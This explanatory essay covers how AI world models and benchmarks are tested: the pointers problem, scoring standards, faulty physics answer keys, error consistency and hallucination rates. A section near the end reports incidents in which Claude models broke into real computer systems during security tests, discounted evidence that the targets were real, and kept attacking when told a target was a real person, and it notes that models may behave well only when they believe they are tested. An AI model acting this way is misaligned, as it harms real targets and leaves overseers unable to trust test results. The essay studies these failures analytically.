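Even an honest AI with an excellent world model may not know how to do what a person wants. Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people value things as their own world models describe them. Someone may want people they will never meet to be happy, not just to look happy. Someone else may want ghosts to really be happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for that person.

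An AI that plans with a person's world model will share that person's mistakes, but if it plans with its own, better model, that model may contain nothing that corresponds to what the person values. Asking the person to rank pictures of possible futures doesn't solve the problem. The person will rank a future low if the pictures show a massacre, but may not notice one that happens out of view, so the AI could learn that people want massacres hidden rather than prevented.

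Many human concepts are easier to translate than ghosts. Wentworth notes that even an alien with a very different world model could recognise trees, because examining one tree helps predict what others are like. An AI's concepts may therefore match people's wherever both have found the same useful pattern. Designers would still need to know how to train the AI to care about that pattern rather than something that merely looks like it. A follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), treats the original puzzle as one of several related problems that readers had confused.

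One reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that people don't have fixed world models, because they learn. The reviewer suggested defining values in a rough model of the world that leaves many details open, and translating every more detailed model back into it. If ι(s) is the rough description of a detailed state s, then the value of s is

value(s) = r(ι(s))

For example, a person may care whether a tree is standing without having any view about its cells. A biologist's model can describe the tree cell by cell, and ι still classifies each arrangement of cells as a standing tree or a fallen one.

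The same method can deal with ghosts, but only if the person's rough model allows for a world without them. Every state in the AI's model will then translate to "no ghosts".

The formula also doesn't determine which translation is right. Suppose a passenger pays extra to avoid row 13 because they want to avoid bad luck. An AI whose world model doesn't include luck could translate this wish into a desire for safety and put them in row 13, which is just as safe. If the passenger learned that the row was harmless, they might be glad to save the money, or they might still feel calmer in row 12 and think that was worth paying for.

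## How should the world models of AI systems be tested?

An AI that moves a superstitious passenger to row 13 is right that the row is no more dangerous than any other, but it may be wrong about what the passenger wants. The score on any test of an AI's world model therefore depends on what the tester counts as right.

### Where will the parcel land?

Suppose a plane flying level at 50 metres per second drops a parcel from a height of 80 metres. Without air resistance, the parcel would fall for about 4 seconds and land about 202 metres ahead of the release point. One AI system predicts that it will land directly below the release point, as many people would. Another predicts that it will land 190 metres ahead. A ground crew will clear everyone within 50 metres of the predicted spot.

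| Standard | "Directly below" | "190 metres ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, to the nearest metre | Wrong | Wrong |
| Agreement with people who expect a straight fall | Right | Wrong |
| Success at keeping people away from the parcel | Wrong | Right |

Each standard suits some purpose. A psychologist who wants a model of human reasoning may prefer the first system, while the ground crew needs the second. Problems arise when a tester measures one thing and reports another, for instance by treating people's approval of an answer as proof that it is true.

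Developers of video models often measure how closely the statistics of generated videos match those of real ones. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, report that these scores are only weakly related to success at planning and control. A blurred texture lowers the score but does little harm to either, while a glass that shatters before anything hits it may look realistic. They also point out that researchers have no generally accepted score for physical correctness. A program can check for particular violations, such as an object that vanishes, or check whether a robot could move in a way that would produce the predicted video.

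These checks are reliable only if their rules are accurate. Chen and Zhu give a tumour shrinking without treatment as an example of an impossible medical prediction, but doctors have documented rare cases of this. A model that correctly predicted such a case would fail the test.

Chen and Zhu prefer to judge a world model by the decisions it supports. A tester can run several robot policies both inside the model and in reality, then check whether they rank in the same order. This test measures something close to what a planner needs, but it covers only the policies compared, and nearly every imperfect model ranks some other pair of policies wrongly.

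### Babies, chimpanzees and language models

Babies may drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, even if they know that unsupported objects fall. In puppet shows staged by psychologists, babies stared longer at objects that floated in mid-air than at objects resting on something, as if they had expected the floating ones to fall.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses this example to explain a distinction psychologists have long relied on. *Competence* is what a system can do or represent, and *performance* is what it does on a given test. A student's test score can overstate their competence if they cheat or understate it if they panic.

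Firestone recommends giving machines the limits that people have, giving people the limits that machines have, or choosing a different version of the task to suit each. In one experiment, people saw meaningless-looking patterns that an image-recognition network had confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The network could answer only with labels from a fixed list. When people also had to choose from a few of those labels, they agreed with the network more often than chance.

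Making a test fairer can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never learned the grammar. His failure to learn it is better evidence that chimpanzees lack a capacity for language than their inability to speak is.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers readily suspect that a good score overstates a language model's competence, but seldom that a bad score understates it. In 2022, for example, Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen added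 a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

Test results also depend on how the question is asked. To test grammar, a tester can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better, or can compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because the model doesn't also have to judge grammar explicitly. Some models also fail a problem when they have to answer immediately but solve it when they can produce more reasoning first.

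Millière and Rathkopf describe a second human-centred bias, which is to dismiss a method because people don't use it. A model that adds numbers by an unfamiliar procedure can still add, as long as the procedure works for new numbers, unlike a memorised table of sums. They accept that researchers have to start from human abilities, which are the best-understood examples, but reject the idea that a machine must work in the same way to have an ability. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, likewise question the assumption that language models should be given tests designed for people.

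If a model's defender can blame any failure on human-centred bias in the test, no failure counts as evidence against the model. Resource rationality has the same problem if a theorist can explain any error by assuming a suitable penalty for thinking. The defender should have to name the obstacle and show that the model's score rises when the tester removes it, as Lampinen did.

A tester can also check separately whether a model perceives the details a question depends on. Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, asked 27 models 8,000 questions about movement and people's goals in real videos. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 57 per cent right, compared with 91 per cent for people on average. To see whether the models had missed relevant details, Gu and colleagues paired 200 of the questions with easier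 ones about something a viewer had to notice in the same frames. Six of the seven models they tested on these pairs got between 70.5 and 86 per cent of the easier questions right, at least 32 percentage points more than they scored on the originals. Failing to notice details therefore explains only part of these six models' failure. The seventh and smallest model did about equally badly on both.

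These models date from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since. The comparison may also favour people, because their answers were collected while the benchmark was being built, before the annotators had reached a consensus.

### How long did people look at the picture?

People can also fail a test for superficial reasons, which makes it hard to say that a machine has reached "human level". *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests of visual question answering. Just over half gave no human score, and only one mentioned a time limit for the people it tested.

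Kang and colleagues then asked people 960 questions about pictures under four conditions. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. When people saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they were right 67 per cent of the time. When the same people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they were right 81 per cent of the time. The same answers from 20 AI models were compared with both scores, and 13 models beat the 67 per cent but only 6 beat the 81 per cent.

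Even 81 per cent doesn't measure what people can do at their best. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, people who saw the question first and had unlimited time scored 61 per cent, while the published human score is 99 per cent. Kang and colleagues showed every picture at a fixed size, so some details may have been too small to see. The published score also covers the full set of questions in their original format, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Questions from V* and two similar tests made up 30 per cent of all questions, but 76 per cent of those that strong models got right and most people got wrong.

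The opposite mistake is to judge machines against an inflated idea of human competence. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls judging other minds this way *anthropofabulation*, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that it threatens comparisons between people and neural networks. A tester can avoid it by giving people the same questions as the machine and reporting how the questions were shown to them.

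### Right answers marked wrong

Some tests are unfair because their questions or official answers are wrong. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored only 32.3 per cent on CritPt, a collection of research-level physics problems, although physicists were reporting that such models were very useful in their work. Ansari, Sun and colleagues, based mainly at Yale University, investigated this contradiction in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) by having physicists check six benchmarks.

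On four of these, the reviewers examined all 250 questions for which automatic graders had rejected the model's answers. The model had made a real error on only 12. In 95 cases the grader had rejected a correct answer, and in the other 143 the question or the official answer was faulty. One grader compared the written forms of two formulas and gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Another problem, about how long an electron took to reach a detector, gave no distance or speed. The model correctly answered that the information was insufficient, but it lost the mark because the official answer was 33 nanoseconds.

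The corrected scores were much higher. On CritPt, GPT-5.6-Sol's average rose from 32.3 to 87.5 per cent. It solved 94.4 per cent of the problems at least once in four attempts, but that is an easier standard, so comparing that figure with the original average would exaggerate the change.

The way the reviewers chose which questions to check probably inflated some of the other rises in score. HLE-Physics consists of the physics questions in a broad academic test called Humanity's Last Exam. The reviewers checked only questions that the model had failed in the audit, and they removed 86 of the 202 text-only questions as faulty. Removing 86 failures would by itself raise the model's score from 47.3 per cent to about 82 per cent (47.3 × 202/116), and its corrected score was 78.7 per cent. The reviewers were right to remove faulty questions, but some of those the model passed may be faulty too.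 Judging the questions was also difficult. Two reviewers examined each of 196 questions across the four benchmarks, and they disagreed about the source of the error on 56, which a third reviewer settled.

The CritPt result is more convincing because the reviewers checked every question in their sample, whatever the model had answered. They had no access to the official solutions, so they worked out their own. They covered only 56 of the 70 problems, but the model scored 82.6 per cent on those before anyone corrected the wording. If it had failed the other 14, its average would still have been 66 per cent, twice the original score. The model could use tools in the new runs, which may also have raised its score.

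Removing the faulty questions makes the model's own systematic errors easier to see. In one problem, a projectile explodes in flight and the fragments land at different times. In all four attempts, the model treated the landing positions as if they were positions at a single moment, and so applied a correct principle where it doesn't hold. In another problem, the model found the three right numbers (48, 16 and 128) but, in all four attempts, added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves.

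### Wrong about the same things

A score also doesn't show which items a system gets wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced *error consistency*, which measures how much more often two systems err on the same items than expected from their accuracies alone.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of the two systems. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right with probability p₁p₂ and both wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The agreement expected by chance is therefore

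c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If c_obs is the agreement that the tester observes, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 1 means the systems are right and wrong on exactly the same items, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict.

Suppose two systems are each right about 80 of 100 items. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 64 items and both to be wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68. If they actually agree on 90, κ is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. They disagree on 10 items, so each errs alone on 5 and both err on 15, compared with the 4 expected by chance. If one of these systems were used to check the other, it would therefore miss far more errors than its accuracy suggests.

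Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks of the time. On line drawings, the average κ was 0.32 between two people and 0.55 between two networks, but close to 0 between a network and a person. Networks with different designs made much the same mistakes, which differed from people's. More recent vision models are closer to people. *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 between models and people for images unlike those in the models' training data.

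People also differ from one another. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which studied how people and models group visual elements, found that agreement between people averaged κ = 0.489 but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812 across pairs. If a tester compares a model with only one person, the result could therefore depend heavily on who that person is. It can also depend on how long people see the picture. Kang and colleagues found that models that process a picture without the question made errors most like those of people who had only glimpsed it. Models that process the two together, particularly the more accurate ones, made errors more like those of people who had unlimited time to look.

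Accuracy also limits how high κ can go. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that as a model's accuracy approaches 100 per cent, its error consistency with people must approach zero. Suppose a person is right about 80 of 100 items and a model about 99, and the model's one error is also one of the person's. They agree on 81 items and would agree on 79.4 by chance, so κ is only 0.08, the highest value possible at those accuracies. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) suggests that differences in accuracy explain at least part of the low consistency that Geirhos and colleagues found. Testers should therefore report the highest κ that the two accuracies allow.

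A high κ doesn't show that two systems work in the same way, because they may both struggle with items that are hard for any method. κ also counts two different wrong answers as agreement, as when a person and a model choose different wrong dots for the same line. Geirhos and colleagues consider a κ of zero more decisive and infer from it that the two systems use different strategies. This inference holds only if the errors are systematic, because two people who add up bills by the same method and slip at random will also have a κ of about zero.

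### An alphabet in a new order

A model trained on most physics textbooks may answer a physics question from memory. To find out whether it can build a world model, testers need a world that its training data didn't cover.

A world model can be tested on a world as small as an alphabet. In the ordinary alphabet, if ABC changes to ABD, then MNO should change to MNP. If a tester shuffles the alphabet so that it begins X, L, D, K, then XLD should change to XLK. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about such puzzles. In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that language models solved ordinary letter puzzles at least as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell found in 2024 that models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that they had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models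 did badly unless they could run a program.

Current models can run programs, so the result is mainly of historical interest. But the difficulty it raised applies to any new environment, because a system may fail at an unfamiliar game by misreading the screen rather than failing to learn the rules. Testers can check for this by asking easier questions about what is on the screen, as Gu and colleagues did for videos.

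In 2025, Ying, Collins and colleagues proposed assessing machines' world models with novel games. The human baseline in such a test should include how quickly people learn as well as how well they eventually play. Suppose a door in a new game opens only when two switches are off. A person works this out after 40 moves and an AI system after 4,000, and from then on both win every time. Their final scores would not show that the system needed a hundred times as much experience. The tester can then move the switches. A player who has learned the rule will need only a few more moves, while one who has memorised a route will have to start again, like the taxi network that got lost after a detour.

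Testers can also teach a model one thing and see what else improves. Gu and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on 1,409 questions about how things move, and another on the same number of questions about people's goals. The first copy improved by 6.0 percentage points on questions about motion and 4.3 on questions about goals. The second improved by 7.3 points on goals but only 1.4 on motion. Learning about motion seems to have carried over better, at least in this model, but Gu and colleagues ran each kind of training only twice.

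Unsolved research problems are new in a stronger sense, since nobody can have memorised the answers. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to AI agents of a kind that had solved open problems in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress than in mathematics and didn't fully solve any of the problems. This result has no human baseline, because people hadn't solved the problems either.

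### Guessing and declining

A wrong world model does less harm if the system can tell where it is likely to be wrong. One way to test this is to ask difficult questions and let the system decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis does this in its AA-Omniscience test. The firm defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of the questions it failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

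*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported rates of 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. If two models each fail to answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, a model with a rate of 59 per cent will give 236 wrong answers and a model with a rate of 4 per cent will give 16.

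The rate has to be read together with accuracy. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but be useless. A cautious model may also decline questions that it would have answered correctly.

Ordinary tests encourage guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and declining earns nothing. A system that has a probability p of being right should answer only if

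p > c/(1 + c)

When wrong answers carry no penalty, a system scores best by always guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and no answer scores 0, the system should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. Testers should set the penalty to reflect the harm a wrong answer would do in practice, and tell the system what the penalty is.

Declining to answer obscure questions is only indirect evidence that a system can tell where its world model fails. People overestimate their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, and machines may do so too. A more direct test would be to ask a system to predict what will happen in unfamiliar physical situations, give a probability for each prediction, and then compare the probabilities with the outcomes. About 90 per cent of the predictions it makes with 90 per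 cent confidence should come true.

### If the model had known it was real

An AI system may do harm because it has a false belief about its situation. Such a system would need a different remedy from one that understands its situation and does harm anyway.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned, even though it looks like an error about the state of the world rather than about what matters. It reached this judgment because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

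An AI system that has been told a situation is simulated may reasonably start out believing it. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and the system then finds evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if the situation is real. The odds should change to about 10 to 1 that it is real. A system that carries on as before either hasn't updated its model of the situation or doesn't act on the updated model.

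A tester can separate these possibilities by correcting the belief, just as telling drivers that a road is open separates a false belief from a preference. Let q be the probability that the system gives to the target being simulated, B the value it places on completing the task, and H the weight it gives to harming a real target. A system that weighs these up will attack if

B > (1 − q)H

If B is 1 and H is 20, it will attack only when q is above 0.95, so convincing it that the target is real should stop it. If H is 0.5, it will attack whether or not it believes the target is real.

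The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran an experiment of this kind after a separate incident in one of its own tests. According to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute replayed the scenario and told Claude Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. When the institute asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful.

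This is evidence against a false belief as the main cause in that scenario, but it isn't conclusive. The model may not have believed the statement, in which case q would have stayed high. The model could recognise the harm when asked separately, but it may not have taken it into account while working on the task. Similarly, chess networks make illegal moves even when the information needed to rule out those moves can be read from the networks' internal states. The result also doesn't settle what caused Anthropic's four cases, which were different incidents.

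Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays but said more often that they were being tested. A system that behaves well because it believes it is being tested may behave differently when it believes it is not. Testers therefore need to vary or measure what a system believes about its situation even when it behaves well.

### What testers expect

Testers' and users' mental models of AI systems can also be wrong. Nobody can test a system on everything, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. Someone who sees a friend invert a matrix can safely assume that the friend can also do simple arithmetic, but the same assumption about a language model may be false.

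MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) describes a 2024 study of such assumptions by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan. They showed participants a question that a person or a language model had answered rightly or wrongly, then asked whether the same person or model would get a related question right. They collected nearly 19,000 predictions across 79 tasks. Participants were good at predicting whether other people would answer correctly, but much worse at predicting this for language models. They also changed their minds more after seeing a model answer wrongly than after seeing it answer rightly.

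A better model can do more harm than a worse one. People stop relying on a weak model when it makes an obvious mistake, but after a strong model answers several hard questions correctly, they may trust it on a related question that it gets wrong. Simpler models did better than very large ones such as GPT-4 in situations where people gave more weight to wrong answers. Rambachan suggested that people might get better at judging models with experience, but the models have changed a great deal since then, so experience with one may mislead people about the next.

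The low physics scores misled people in the other direction, since anyone who relied on them would have expected GPT-5.6-Sol to fail at problems it could solve. Before a test, testers could write down which questions they expect the system to get right and how confident they are. If it fails where they were sure it would succeed, they have found an error in their own model of the system and can look for other tasks where they made the same assumption.
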